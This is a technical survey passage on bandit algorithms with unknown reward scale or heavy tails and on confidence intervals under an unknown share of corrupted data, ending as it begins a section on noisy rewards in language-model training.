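Underestimating the standard deviation of the rewards can also make an algorithm fail, even without any rare, enormous reward. Fan and Glynn studied this failure in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (2021).

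UCB margins of √(2 log t/N) suit normal rewards with standard deviation 1, where t is the round and N is the number of times the arm has been tried. Suppose there are two arms whose mean rewards differ by 0.2. If the better arm's first reward is more than 0.2 + √(2 log T) below its mean, the learner is unlikely to try that arm again within T rounds. For a million rounds, this distance is 5.46. The probability that a normal reward falls that far below its mean is 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ if the standard deviation is 1, but 0.3% if it is really 2.

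The learner then loses about 200,000, so this accident adds about 630 to its expected regret. Over a billion rounds, it adds about 90,000, although log T is only 50% larger. In general, if the true standard deviation is σ instead of 1, the regret grows roughly as T^(1−1/σ²), which is T^(3/4) for σ = 2.

Fan and Glynn also found that if an algorithm has the lowest possible expected regret when its assumptions are correct, the probability that its regret exceeds x falls only about as fast as 1/x, until x is close to the maximum possible regret. Such algorithms explore so little that a few unlucky early rewards can make the best arm look inferior for the rest of the run. Wider margins make large losses rarer but raise the average regret.

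### Margins that grow slowly

Ashutosh and colleagues also showed that a learner can come as close to logarithmic regret as it likes without knowing the scale. Their algorithm R-UCB chooses the arm with the highest value of

average reward + √(f(t)·log t/N),

where f(t) rises without limit but more slowly than any power of t. Standard UCB has a constant in place of f(t), and the right constant depends on σ. Since f(t) eventually exceeds every constant, R-UCB works for any σ if it runs for long enough.

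The proof requires the margins to fail with probability at most t⁻⁴ in round t. If the rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this holds once f(t) exceeds 8σ². From then on, the regret is at most the sum of 4·f(t)·log t/Δ + 4Δ over the inferior arms. With f(t) = log t and σ = 2, the guarantee starts after e³² (about 80 trillion) rounds, or about 2.5 million years at one decision per second.

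If f(t) grows faster, the guarantee holds from an earlier round, but the learner explores more. The last column of the table estimates how many times the learner tries the worse of two arms in a million rounds when the gap is 0.2, ignoring random noise.

| f(t) | Guarantee starts, σ = 2 | Guarantee starts, σ = 10 | Tries of the worse arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (standard UCB for σ = 2) | at once | never | 9,000 |
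| log t | round 8 × 10¹³ | round 10³⁴⁷ | 4,200 |
| (log t)² | round 286 | round 2 × 10¹² | 41,000 |

The proof applies only from these times onward, but the algorithm may work well long before. Ashutosh and colleagues note that UCB with a known σ can use any constant above 2σ² instead of 8σ². For σ = 2, 2σ² is 8, and log t exceeds 8 after about 3,000 rounds.

Their simulations also suggest that the bounds are loose. They ran R-UCB 200 times on two normal arms, one with mean 1.7 and standard deviation 1, the other with mean 3.7 and standard deviation 3. f(t) = (log t)² did worse than the slower-growing (log t)^1.6 at every horizon, although in theory it might do better at short ones. Both had far less regret than the bounds allow.

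A rough guess at the scale can shorten the wait. If somebody believes σ is about 8, the learner can use f(t) = 512 + log t, where 512 is 8 × 8². In a second simulation, this guess was too low because the better arm had a standard deviation of 10, but the learner still had less regret than with f(t) = log t alone. Because log t keeps growing, a wrong guess doesn't remove the long-run guarantee.

For heavy-tailed rewards, Ashutosh and colleagues propose R-UCB-G, which counts any reward larger than f(t) in absolute value as 0 and uses a margin of 1/log f(t) + 16·f(t)·log t/N. The first term is the same for all arms, so it doesn't affect the choice, but the second is very large. By the same estimate as in the table, R-UCB-G with f(t) = (log t)² tries the worse arm about 170,000 times in a million rounds. Its regret bound is informative only once log f(t) exceeds 2/Δ. With the same f and a gap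 of Δ = 0.2, that takes about 10⁶⁴ rounds.

A similar delay appears when the learner is judged only on naming the best arm at the end. *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan, 2019) studies this problem with arms ranked by a mixture of average loss and risk. When only the average matters, its method ignores observations above n^q after n tries of an arm, for a chosen q between 0 and 1. The probability of naming the wrong arm after T total tries then falls as exp(−γT^(1−q)), where γ depends on the arms. With known moments, it can fall as exp(−γ′T).

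A smaller q makes the error fall faster, but the bound then applies only after more tries. If the second moment is at most 10 and the gap is 0.5, the proof requires n^q to exceed 240. That takes 57,600 tries per arm with q = 0.5 and 3.3 billion with q = 0.25. In simulations, Kagrecha and colleagues found their method competitive with standard methods that are given the moments.

### An unknown range

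Hadiji and Stoltz studied how much regret increases when rewards are bounded but their range is unknown, in *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits* (2020). They compared two kinds of guarantee. An instance-specific guarantee describes how regret grows with T when the arms' distributions stay fixed. A worst-case guarantee covers all distributions, including those whose gaps are hardest to detect at the given T.

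With a fixed number of arms, a learner that knows the range of the rewards can achieve instance-specific regret of order log T and worst-case regret of order √T over T rounds. Without knowing the range, it can still achieve worst-case regret of order √T, but its instance-specific regret is then also at least of order √T. More generally, if the worst-case regret is at most Φ times the width of the range, the instance-specific regret is at least of order T/Φ. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, this lower bound is 1,000 when Φ is 1,000 and 100 when Φ is 10,000.

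The reason is again that an arm may have a rare reward. Suppose A always gives 1, and B either always gives 0 or gives 2/β with a small probability β and 0 otherwise. If B has the rare reward, its mean is 2 and the range has width 2/β, so the guarantee allows a regret of 2Φ/β, which is T/8 when β = 16Φ/T. Each round spent on A then adds 1 to the regret, so the learner must usually discover that B is better. To do so, it has to keep trying B for about 1/β, or T/(16Φ), rounds, even if every try gives 0. If B always gives 0, each of these tries adds 1 to the regret.

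This problem arises only when the upper end of the reward range is unknown. Do and Nguyen point to algorithms by Honda and Takemura that have logarithmic regret when the learner knows the highest possible reward but no lower limit, provided that the best arm's tails are light. If an arm's rare large losses have not yet appeared, it looks better than it is, so the learner keeps trying it until they do. But the learner may abandon an arm whose rare large gains have not appeared, because it looks worse than it is.

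### An unknown moment bound

Not knowing the scale of rewards increases regret more when the rewards are heavy-tailed. Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues (2024), in *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, proved that no algorithm without p and u can match the worst-case regret of one that has them, unless the distributions satisfy some further assumption. (The ε in their title is p − 1.) In an open problem at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, Genalti and Metelli asked what the best possible rates are, which algorithms attain them, and whether some assumption is the best substitute for knowing p and u.

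A year later, Genalti and Metelli (2026), in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, answered the first two questions. Their lower bound uses the same two versions of arm B. They measure the scale of the rewards by u^(1/p), which for p = 2 is the square root of the second moment. When B pays 2/β with probability β, that scale is 2/√β, far less than the width of the range. The permitted regret is therefore only 2Φ/√β. Setting this equal to T/8 gives β = (16Φ/T)², so the learner has to try B about (T/(16Φ))² times to rule out the rare reward. For general p, the instance-specific regret is at least of order

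(T/Φ)^(p/(p−1)).

As p grows, the exponent approaches 1, which gives Hadiji and Stoltz's result for an unknown range.

This trade-off alone also implies a lower bound on worst-case regret. If B always gives a reward of 0, the largest reward is 1, so the guarantee permits a regret of at most Φ. For p = 2, Φ must then be at least of order (T/Φ)², so it is at least of order T^(2/3). If the learner knows the moment bound, the worst-case regret is of order T^(1/2). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 with the bound known, compared with at least 10,000 without it.

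A learner can reduce its regret on ordinary problems by accepting a larger worst-case regret. At p = 2, a worst-case factor of 100,000 allows an instance-specific regret of about 100. But no version of this trade-off gives both logarithmic regret and a worst-case guarantee that grows as T to a power below 1.

### Exploring on a fixed schedule

A very simple algorithm attains these rates, up to logarithms. Genalti and Metelli call it AdaR-ETC, where ETC stands for "explore then commit". For finite variance and a balance between the two guarantees, it works as follows:

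1. Try the K arms in turn for K·B + K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) rounds, where B = 8 log(K·T³).
2. Divide each arm's rewards into B blocks and estimate its mean by median-of-means.
3. Choose the arm with the highest estimate in all remaining rounds.

With two arms and a million rounds, B is 338 and the learner explores for 13,276 rounds, or 6,638 per arm. It explores for this long regardless of the rewards it sees. An algorithm that stopped exploring early because one arm looked poor would reduce regret somewhat on easy problems but be more likely to miss a rare large reward.

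The constants are much less favourable than the rates. Each block contains 19 rewards, so the median-of-means argument guarantees an error of at most 2σ/√19, or 0.46σ. The learner could therefore commit to an arm 0.9σ worse than the best, so the worst-case guarantee rules out hardly anything at this horizon. On normal data the estimates are far better. Their standard error is about 0.016σ, so the learner would almost certainly detect a gap of 0.2σ. With that gap, it would lose about 1,330σ in reward over its 6,638 tries of the worse arm.

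There is also a trade-off in how regret grows with the number of arms, K. For p = 2, a schedule can make the worst-case regret proportional to √K while the instance-specific regret on problems with equal gaps hardly depends on K. Extra exploration reduces the worst-case factor to K^(1/3) but raises the instance-specific factor to K^(1/3). The learner must also know T in advance. Genalti and Metelli expect that restarting with increasingly long horizons would remove this requirement while adding some logarithmic factors, but they do not prove this.

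### When the moment order is unknown too

Median-of-means uses neither p nor u. Only the length of the exploration phase depends on p, so a learner that doesn't know p can explore as if p were 2. Its worst-case regret is then of order T^((p+2)/(3p)), compared with T^(p/(2p−1)) if it knows p but not u, and T^(1/p) if it knows both. The table shows these rates for a million rounds and a fixed number of arms, ignoring constants, logarithms and the scale factor u^(1/p). In the last two columns the learner knows neither p nor u.

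| True p | Knows p and u | Knows only p | Explores as if p = 2 | Explores as if p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 32,000 |
| 1.5 | 10,000 | 32,000 | 46,000 | 32,000 |
| 1.1 | 285,000 | 316,000 | 433,000 | 390,000 |

A learner that assumes p = 1.5 explores for longer, which protects it better against heavy tails but wastes rounds when the variance is finite. Genalti and Metelli prove that such a compromise is unavoidable, because any algorithm that keeps the best balanced rate at p = 2 can do no better than the rates in the fourth column, up to logarithms, at lower values of p.

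For every fixed p above 1, the regret grows more slowly than the horizon T, but no single bound that grows more slowly than T holds for all such p. For any algorithm and any horizon, there is a p close to 1 for which the regret can be proportional to T, even after dividing by the scale of the rewards.

### Assumptions that can replace the scale

Certain assumptions about the shape of the best arm's distribution make up for not knowing p and u. The assumption that Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues use is truncated non-positivity. For every M ≥ 0, the rewards larger than M in absolute value must contribute zero or less to the best arm's mean:

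E[X·1(|X| > M)] ≤ 0.

This condition holds, for example, when a network operator counts each delay as a negative reward, because all the rewards are negative. Truncation, which replaces extreme rewards with zero, can then only raise the best arm's expected average, so it doesn't cause the learner to abandon that arm. The AdaR-UCB algorithm sets its cut-off from the data and comes close to the regret of algorithms that know p and u. It needs some extra exploration to find the cut-off, and it is not yet known whether this can be avoided.

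Adding a constant to every reward can break the condition, even though it doesn't change which arm is best. For example, a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 violates the condition.

Symmetry doesn't have this drawback. If each arm's distribution is symmetric about its mean, a rare large gain is matched by an equally likely large loss, and the two cancel in the mean. Tamás, Szentpéteri and Csáji used this in 2025 to design an algorithm that needs no distribution parameters and has regret of order log² T. Another substitute is a known bound on the kurtosis, which Lattimore used in 2017 to obtain guarantees that adapt to an unknown scale. Kurtosis has no units, so a bound on it may be easier to justify than a bound on the variance.

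Neither symmetry nor truncated non-positivity fits investments with occasional huge gains. A common model for these is the Pareto distribution, whose extreme values are all gains. Its probability of a reward above x falls as x^(−α), where α is the tail index. Genalti and Metelli observed in their statement of the open problem that AdaR-UCB still has good guarantees for Pareto rewards, which suggested that a broader condition was possible.

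### Visible tails

Do and Nguyen propose such a condition in a November 2026 preprint. The condition is meant to ensure that the rewards a learner has seen vary enough for it to anticipate those it has not seen.

Consider any set of rewards that the sample may have missed, and let r be its probability. Let h = E[(X − μ)·1(X in the set)] be what these rewards contribute to the mean, measured from the true mean μ. Let v be the variance of the remaining rewards, multiplied by 1 − r. The distribution is visible, with constants a and q, if

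h ≤ a·√(r·v)

for every set with r between 0 and q. A set of probability r typically stays hidden for about 1/r tries, and after that many tries the standard error of the mean of the other rewards is about √(r·v). Visibility therefore means that the hidden part of the mean is at most about a standard errors. A learner that multiplies its usual margin by a suitable factor covers it.

Suppose an arm gives a reward of x with probability 1%, and otherwise gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. If x is 10, a must be about 1. If x is 1,000, a must be about 100, because the size of the rare reward can hardly be inferred from the ordinary ones. Alternatively, q can be set below 1%. The condition then no longer depends on the rare reward, and the learner tries the arm enough times at the start to see it.

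Do and Nguyen's algorithm, VT-UCB, turns the condition into an index:

1. Try each arm about 32 log T times and record the median reward. Use these rewards for nothing else.
2. Collect at least 2ℓ/q new rewards from each arm, where ℓ is about 24 log T.
3. Of an arm's n new rewards, discard the ℓ furthest from the median and average the rest.
4. Compute the width w = √(2Vℓ/n) + 9ℓM/n, where V is the mean squared distance of the remaining rewards from the median and M is the largest such distance.
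5. Choose the arm with the highest value of average + 3(1 + a)·w, and recompute its index after each new reward.

The best arm has to be visible, but the other arms need only finite means. Each of them adds regret at the rate for its own moment order and scale, and the learner doesn't have to estimate either one. If an arm has standard deviation σ and gap Δ, the learner tries it at most log T·[C₀ + (C₁σ/Δ)²] times in expectation, where C₀ = 40 + 50/q and C₁ = 4,000(1 + a).

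Regret is still logarithmic when an inferior arm has a finite mean but no finite moment of any higher order, though the multiplier of log T can be very large. Do and Nguyen construct an arm that usually gives a higher reward than the best arm but has rare, very large losses. Any algorithm that has logarithmic regret for all visible distributions with a certain fixed a and q must try this arm so often that the multiplier grows about as fast as e^(0.27/Δ)/Δ. The exponential factor alone is about 230 for a gap Δ of 0.05 and 640 billion for a gap of 0.01.

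### Which distributions the condition covers

Do and Nguyen also prove a converse. Suppose an algorithm's number of tries obeys the bound above, with any constants C₀ and C₁, whenever the best arm always pays the same amount. Then for every distribution that is not visible with a = 4C₁ and q = min(1/2, 1/(8C₀)), there is a problem whose best arm has that distribution and in which the algorithm's regret grows as a power of T. If C₀ = 5 and C₁ = 3, for example, this holds for every distribution that is not visible with a = 12 and q = 2.5%. The proof compares such a distribution with a version that lacks the rare rewards. The bound on the number of tries makes the algorithm give up on the second version too early, so it often gives up on the first as well.

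The condition covers several earlier assumptions. Every symmetric distribution with a finite mean is visible with a = √(3/2) ≈ 1.22 and q = 1/4. VT-UCB therefore improves the earlier rate for symmetric distributions from log² T to log T, and only the best arm has to be symmetric. Pareto distributions with a tail index between 1.5 and 2 are also visible, but with a ≈ 48 and q = 1/2,313.

Neither truncated non-positivity nor visibility implies the other. A second version of visibility measures rewards from zero instead of from their mean. It includes every truncated non-positive distribution, every symmetric distribution, and Pareto distributions whose tail index exceeds 1 by at least a fixed amount. But adding a constant to all the rewards makes the algorithm for this version explore more.

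Visibility also excludes some distributions that look harmless. An arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise is not visible for any a if q is 1% or more, because a run of zeros has no spread. A learner that knew the rewards lay between 0 and 1 could handle this arm easily. The converse does not apply to such a learner, because the bound on its number of tries would include a term for the range. Do and Nguyen's answer about the best assumption therefore holds for learners whose exploration depends on the spread of the rewards in this way.

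### Constants that somebody must supply

Users of VT-UCB must supply a, q and the horizon T, but not the moment order, variance or range of the rewards. Restarting the algorithm with longer horizons removes the need to know T and multiplies the regret bound by four, but no comparable method removes the need to supply a and q.

Smaller constants in the guarantee may be possible. With a = √(3/2) and q = 1/4, the values that cover symmetric rewards, VT-UCB has C₀ = 240 and C₁ of about 8,900. Do and Nguyen prove only that C₀ must be at least 3.5 and C₁ at least 1.9, and these lower limits apply only to algorithms that can handle every best arm visible with this a and q, including asymmetric ones. With a gap of one standard deviation, the upper bound on the number of tries falls below the total number of rounds only after about 1.7 billion rounds.

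The effect appears in their own simulation, where they ran VT-UCB 200 times for 20,000 rounds on two normal arms with standard deviation 1 and a gap of 0.3. The average regret was 2,866, compared with 3,000 for choosing the two arms equally often and 53 for UCB with a known variance. Even after 20,000 tries of one arm, the algorithm's margin would be 2.78, far wider than the gap. With less trimming than the theorem permits, the regret was still 2,252. The simulation tested whether adding a constant to all rewards affects the algorithm, and the constant had no effect.

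The unknown scale is also a problem when choosing a and q. Every distribution with finite variance is visible for some a and q, so assuming visibility without specifying these constants is no stronger than assuming finite variance. Do and Nguyen prove that no algorithm can have logarithmic regret for all visible distributions without being given a and q. A learner can instead increase its assumed a and 1/q slowly over time. Its regret is then larger by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly but is unbounded, like f(t) in R-UCB.

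## 2024–2026: error bars when the share of corrupted data is unknown

The median estimates a normal mean well even when ε, the share of corrupted data, is unknown, but its error bound depends on ε. For 10,000 scores with standard deviation 1, Luo and Gao give a 95% error bound of 0.035 if all the scores are genuine and 0.16 if 5% are false, and we can't tell from the data which bound applies.

The simplest approach is to always allow for 5% corruption, but for normal data the rank-based interval for the median is then never shorter than about 0.13. Luo and Gao looked for an adaptive interval, which is valid for every share up to 5% but gets shorter when the data are cleaner. Such intervals exist, but the shortest have length of order 1/√log n + 1/√log(1/ε) instead of 1/√n + ε.

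If the data happen to be clean, halving the interval takes four times as much data when ε is known. When ε is unknown, log n has to quadruple, so the sample size must grow from n to n⁴, for example from 1,000 to 10¹².

### A contaminated sample that looks clean

Suppose a statistician has a million observations from a standard normal distribution, all genuine, but must allow for 5% false ones. Another explanation of the data is that the clean mean is 0.012 and an adversary has added false values to hide it. The false values must make up the difference between a standard normal distribution and the genuine 95%, so their density would have to be

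q(x) = 20φ(x) − 19φ(x − 0.012),

where φ is the standard normal density. These values average about −0.23 and otherwise look much like normal data, so none of them stands out.

The formula fails only above about 4.3, where the genuine data, with mean 0.012, produce slightly more values than a standard normal distribution would, which makes q negative. Huber's adversary cannot remove genuine values, so the imitation is imperfect there. If the adversary adds no false values above 4.3, the mixture and the standard normal distribution differ by at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ in the probability of any event. Over a million observations, the difference is at most 2.4 percentage points.

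An interval with 95% coverage must therefore contain 0.012 in at least 92% of clean samples with mean 0, and by symmetry the same is true of −0.012. A statistician who knew the data were clean could use an interval of ±0.002.

With a hundred million observations, the same calculation gives ±0.010, compared with ±0.0002 when the data are known to be clean. The ±0.010 interval barely shrinks with more data because the flaw in the imitation lies in the far tail of the normal distribution, and seeing slightly further into that tail takes far more data. The term 1/√log(1/ε) arises because any data that really are false can also hide the flaw.

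### Finding the mean from the tails

Luo and Gao's interval uses the same tails. Their method calculates a lower and an upper limit for the mean θ at many distances t from the centre. The lower limit for t = 3 works as follows:

1. A standard normal variable falls below −3 with probability 0.135%. Double this to 0.27%.
2. Find the value below which 0.27% of the data lie, and add 3. In a large clean sample this gives about θ + 0.22.
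3. Subtract 2/t, which is 0.67.

The result is a valid lower limit whatever the false values are. Low false values can only push it down, and high ones reduce the share of data in the lower tail by at most a relative 5%. About 0.98% of the clean distribution lies below θ − 2.33, so at least 0.93% of the contaminated distribution does. The 0.27th percentile of a large sample is therefore below θ − 2.33, and the result after step 2 is at most θ + 0.67.

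The upper limit mirrors the lower one. Luo and Gao compute both limits for every t from 1.6 to a maximum that grows with n, then keep the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. All the limits hold simultaneously with 95% probability, so the user does not have to choose t or know ε. A larger t gives tighter limits as long as the false values make up a smaller share than the tail beyond t. If they make up a larger share, they can move the limit for that t far from the mean. That limit is still valid, but a smaller t then determines the interval.

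The orders of magnitude leave out constants that matter a lot, so the next table gives calculated lengths of 95% intervals for clean normal data with standard deviation 1.

| Interval | 1 million observations | 100 million observations |
|---|---|---|
| Data known to be clean | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| Lower bound for any adaptive interval | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Fixed allowance for 5% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Luo and Gao's formula | 0.90 | 0.74 |

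Luo and Gao use their formula to prove that an interval can keep shrinking as the sample grows, but at any realistic sample size the interval with a fixed allowance is much shorter. The rise from 1,000 to 10¹² observations illustrates how fast the required sample size grows, not how much data a particular width needs.

A lower limit on contamination helps far more than extra data. If the statistician knows that ε is at most ε_max, the best length on clean data is of order

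1/√n + ε_max/√log(n·ε_max² + e).

Lowering ε_max from 5% to 0.5% therefore shortens the interval roughly tenfold when n is very large. Once ε_max is as small as 1/√n, not knowing ε lengthens the interval by at most a constant factor.

Luo and Gao also show that the same order of length is possible for larger shares of corrupted data, up to 49%. If up to 99% of the data may be corrupted, the statistician can use list-decodable learning to build a confidence set from a few separate intervals whose total length still has that order.

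### Tail shape, deletions and unknown scale

The imitation of clean normal data is imperfect because normal tails fall off so quickly. The Laplace distribution, with density ½·exp(−|x − θ|), has heavier tails, and shifting it by r raises its density by at most a factor of e^r at any point. If r is at most log(20/19), or 0.051, the false values can make up the difference everywhere and the imitation is perfect. An adaptive interval must therefore extend 0.051 on each side of the true mean, even with unlimited clean data. An interval with a fixed allowance for 5% corruption also extends 0.051 on each side for large clean Laplace samples, so no adaptive interval can improve on it.

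Student's t distributions have the same problem. Lighter tails reduce the penalty for not knowing ε. For the average of three independent uniform variables, the best adaptive length is of order (1/n + ε)^(1/3), so halving the interval on clean data takes eight times as many observations. If ε is known, the order is 1/√n + ε in all these cases. When ε is unknown, the length of the interval therefore depends largely on the shape of the clean distribution, even though that shape hardly affects how well a statistician can estimate the centre.

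An adversary who can also delete genuine values can make corrupted normal data look like clean normal data with a different mean. Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0.125 apart differ by 5% in total variation distance, so replacing 5% of the probability turns one into the other. Luo and Gao show that, against this adversary, no adaptive interval shrinks as n grows.

Not knowing the standard deviation σ of the clean data has the same effect. The median absolute deviation estimates σ with a relative error of order 1/√n + ε, but even a small error makes it unsafe to use this estimate in the formula. For example, if 95% of the values are genuine, with mean 0.04 and standard deviation 0.99, a suitable choice of the 5% false values makes the whole mixture exactly standard normal. This is possible because the genuine values have slightly thinner tails than a standard normal,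 which leaves room for false values everywhere.

Knowing σ to within a factor of two is not enough to avoid this. But a statistician who knows ε to within a factor of two can achieve the order σ(1/√n + ε) without any information about σ.

### Proportions and networks

Yes-or-no reports, like those on the two restaurants, have no tail where a flaw could appear. Cho and colleagues study reports that each give the number of successes in m trials with the same success rate p, such as how many of m similar questions a diner answers with "yes".

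As m grows, the count looks more like a normal variable and its tails begin to provide evidence. With p = 0.5 and up to 5% false reports, perfect imitation is possible between 0.474 and 0.526 for m = 1, but only between about 0.4997 and 0.5003 for m = 100. For p well away from 0 and 1, the best adaptive length is of order

(1/√m)·(1/√log n + 1/√log(1/ε)) + 1/m,

compared with (1/√m)·(1/√n + ε) + (1/m)·(1/n + ε) if ε is known. The term 1/m does not shrink with more reports.

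The interval is shorter when p is close to 0 or 1. In the earlier case where every report is "no", 10,000 reports give a 95% interval from 0 to about 0.0015. Cho and colleagues' general method tests each possible p and keeps the values that the test does not reject. These values might not form an interval, so the method includes an extra step that makes the tests consistent with one another.

The result is much worse for the random network that Jain and colleagues studied, in which an adversary controls the links of some nodes. Estimating the link probability is about as easy as in the binomial problem with m = n, but Cho and colleagues prove that no valid interval can become shorter as the unknown share of corrupted nodes falls. An interval that did could be used to distinguish this kind of network from one with hidden communities in cases where earlier work proved this impossible.

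### Outliers measured with the same noise

Some false data come from measuring the wrong thing with a reliable instrument. For example, a few cells of another type may get into a sequencing experiment, even though the laboratory measures every cell the same way. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026) study this case in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*. In their model, a share 1−ε of the measured objects have the true value θ, the others have arbitrary values, and every measurement adds normal noise with standard deviation σ.

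Corrupted data can no longer imitate clean data perfectly, because a mixture of normal distributions with the same spread and different means always has a larger variance than any one of them. Suppose the clean mean is 0.002 and 5% of the objects have the value −0.038. With σ = 1, the measurements have mean 0 and variance 1.000076. With a hundred million observations, the standard error of the variance is 0.00014, so the excess is only about half a standard error and could easily be missed. If the shift were ten times as large, the excess variance would be a hundred times as large, which is easy to detect with this many observations.

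In general, a shift of r adds variance of order r², and the sampling error of the variance is of order 1/√n. The statistician can therefore rule out shifts larger than order n^(−1/4). With L = max(1, log(e·n·ε²)), the optimal length when ε is unknown is of order

σ·(n^(−1/4) + √(ε/L)),

compared with σ·(1/√n + ε/√L) when ε is known.

If σ is also unknown, a slightly larger variance is no longer evidence of false data, so the statistician has to rely on subtler features of the distribution. Wang and colleagues give an interval with width of order σ·(n^(−1/8) + ε^(1/4)/√L) if ε is at most one third, and prove that no interval can improve on the n^(−1/8) part. If larger shares are possible, their lower bound on the width rises to at least order n^(−1/16).

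Their method tests each candidate mean μ by asking whether the rest of the data could come from a real distribution. For known σ, it calculates

Υ(t) = 2·exp(−iμt + σ²t²/2)·φ̂(t) − 1,

where i is the imaginary unit and φ̂(t) is the average of exp(itX) over the observations X. The factor exp(σ²t²/2) removes the effect of the noise, and subtracting 1 removes half of the data, which the method attributes to μ. If μ is the true mean, what remains is a probability distribution and |Υ(t)| is at most 1, apart from sampling error. For clean data with mean 0, |Υ(t)|² is close to 5 − 4cos(μt), or about 1 + 2μ²t². The excess is again of order μ², which gives the rate n^(−1/4). Wang and colleagues show that the calculation takes only polynomial time.

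Wang and colleagues prove that an interval that is valid for arbitrary false values cannot also reach the shorter length possible when all the false values carry the same noise. The user therefore has to decide beforehand whether to assume this about the instrument's noise.

### Regression without a price

In one form of regression, not knowing ε does not worsen the rate. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (Xie, Gao and Lafferty, 2025) studies the case where some of the errors in the outcome are arbitrary, but the features are accurate and the errors are independent of them.

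Consider a trial that assigns each patient to a drug (x = 1) or a placebo (x = −1) by tossing a coin. The outcome is y = βx + z, where z is an error, and a faulty laboratory makes some of the errors very large without regard to the group. Large errors can then distort the results of both groups, but they do not favour either one. For a single feature, the 95% interval consists of every β for which

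|Σ tanh(xᵢβ − yᵢ)·xᵢ| ≤ 2.9·√(Σ xᵢ²).

At the true β, each term of the sum on the left is tanh(−zᵢ)·xᵢ. Its size is at most 1, and a coin toss determines its sign. With 10,000 patients, the sum therefore stays within ±290 in more than 95% of trials, whatever the errors are. This limit does not depend on ε, so the user does not need to know ε.

The interval's length is of order 1/√n divided by 1−ε, the best possible order even when ε is known. If half the errors are corrupted, the interval is about twice as long as on clean data. When there are several features, the method first removes the effect of those other than the one being studied. The guarantee then requires n to be large compared with p²/(1−ε)⁴, where p is here the number of features. The guarantee also covers genuine errors with very heavy tails, such as Cauchy errors. The user need not know the exact scale of the genuine errors,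 but must supply a cut-off no larger than the order of that scale. A cut-off that is much too small increases the sample size required.

The same reasoning fails for a mean. A mean is the coefficient of a feature that equals 1 for everybody, so false values that are mostly too high or mostly too low do not cancel. The reasoning also fails if the laboratory falsifies results only in the drug group. If the features themselves can be false, even the best estimate of all the coefficients has an error that includes a term of order ε.

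The next table shows how much more data it takes to halve an interval when the data happen to be clean.

| What the statistician wants to know | ε known | ε unknown | ε and noise scale unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mean, arbitrary false values | 4 times | from n to n⁴ | no amount is enough |
| Normal mean, false values with the same noise | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |
| Regression coefficient, errors independent of features | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times, with a suitable cut-off |

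### Many dimensions

In October 2026, Diakonikolas and colleagues extended the problem to d-dimensional normal data with standard deviation 1 in every direction. They measure a confidence set by its diameter, the largest distance between two of its points. With ε known only to be at most 5%, and at a fixed confidence level, the best diameter is of order

1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε).

If the share of corrupted data, ε, is known, the width of the error bars is √(d/n) + ε, ignoring constants, where n is the number of records and d is the number of measurements in each. For a million clean records with 100 measurements each, the width is 0.01 if ε is known and 0.33 if it is unknown. Most of that difference is not due to the number of measurements, since the width with ε unknown would still be 0.27 with a single measurement per record.

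To build the best confidence set, a statistician projects the records onto a line in every direction and computes Luo and Gao's lower limit for the mean along each line. The set contains the points that satisfy all of these limits. But the time needed to check all directions grows exponentially with the dimension d.

Diakonikolas and colleagues present evidence that no fast method can match this set. They consider statistical-query algorithms, which have no access to individual records and can only query the average of a bounded function over the data distribution, with each answer accurate to within a tolerance τ. Estimating such an average to that accuracy takes about 1/τ² records. To obtain a diameter of order 1/√m, where m is at most a small power of d, such an algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance as small as d^(−cm), for some constant c. A tolerance that small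 corresponds to about d^(2cm) records.

The adversary in the proof picks one secret direction and shifts the clean mean along it. It then chooses false records so that the first m moments in that direction match those of a standard normal distribution (the k-th moment is the average of the k-th power). The data are exactly normal in every perpendicular direction. An algorithm that relies on averages must therefore either find the secret direction among exponentially many or measure higher moments very precisely.

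This is strong evidence, but not proof, that every fast algorithm fails. Many common methods fit the statistical-query model, but an algorithm that uses the details of individual records might not. Estimation with unknown ε has no such barrier.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also give an algorithm that nearly matches the lower bound. It takes a number m from the user and works as follows:

1. Find a rough centre with a fast robust estimator, using separate records.
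2. Collect about dᵐ further records. For each possible false share δ on a grid, look for weights that make the weighted records resemble normal data around that centre. No weight may exceed 1/(n(1−δ)), and the moments must agree up to a degree of about log(1/δ)/9, but no higher than m/4.
3. Take the smallest δ for which such weights exist.
4. Return a ball around the centre with radius 11/√k, where k is the highest degree of moment that the algorithm compared for this δ.

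If the centre is far from the true mean, no small δ passes the test, so the ball is large enough to contain the mean. Comparing moments also allows for small errors in the centre. If the algorithm required a share 1−δ of the data to follow an exact normal distribution around the estimated centre, even clean data would fail for every δ below 1 unless the centre were exactly equal to the true mean.

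Step 2 is a linear program, and the total running time is d raised to a power proportional to m. The diameter is of the best possible order, plus a term of order 1/√m. The lower bound shows that statistical-query algorithms with this running time cannot avoid the extra term.

The guarantee is useful only as theory. With the stated constants, a radius below one standard deviation requires k ≥ 122 and m ≥ 488, which would take 10⁴⁸⁸ records in ten dimensions.

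## 2025–2026: noisy rewards in language-model training

Developers train language models by reinforcement learning with two main kinds of reward. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, a verifier compares the model's answer with a reference answer or runs the model's code on tests. It returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For other tasks, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a reward function to their choices.

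The clean reward is whether an answer is really correct, or how good a response is. Even a small training run can produce 90,000 answers, too many for people to check, and human comparisons don't give a numerical reward.

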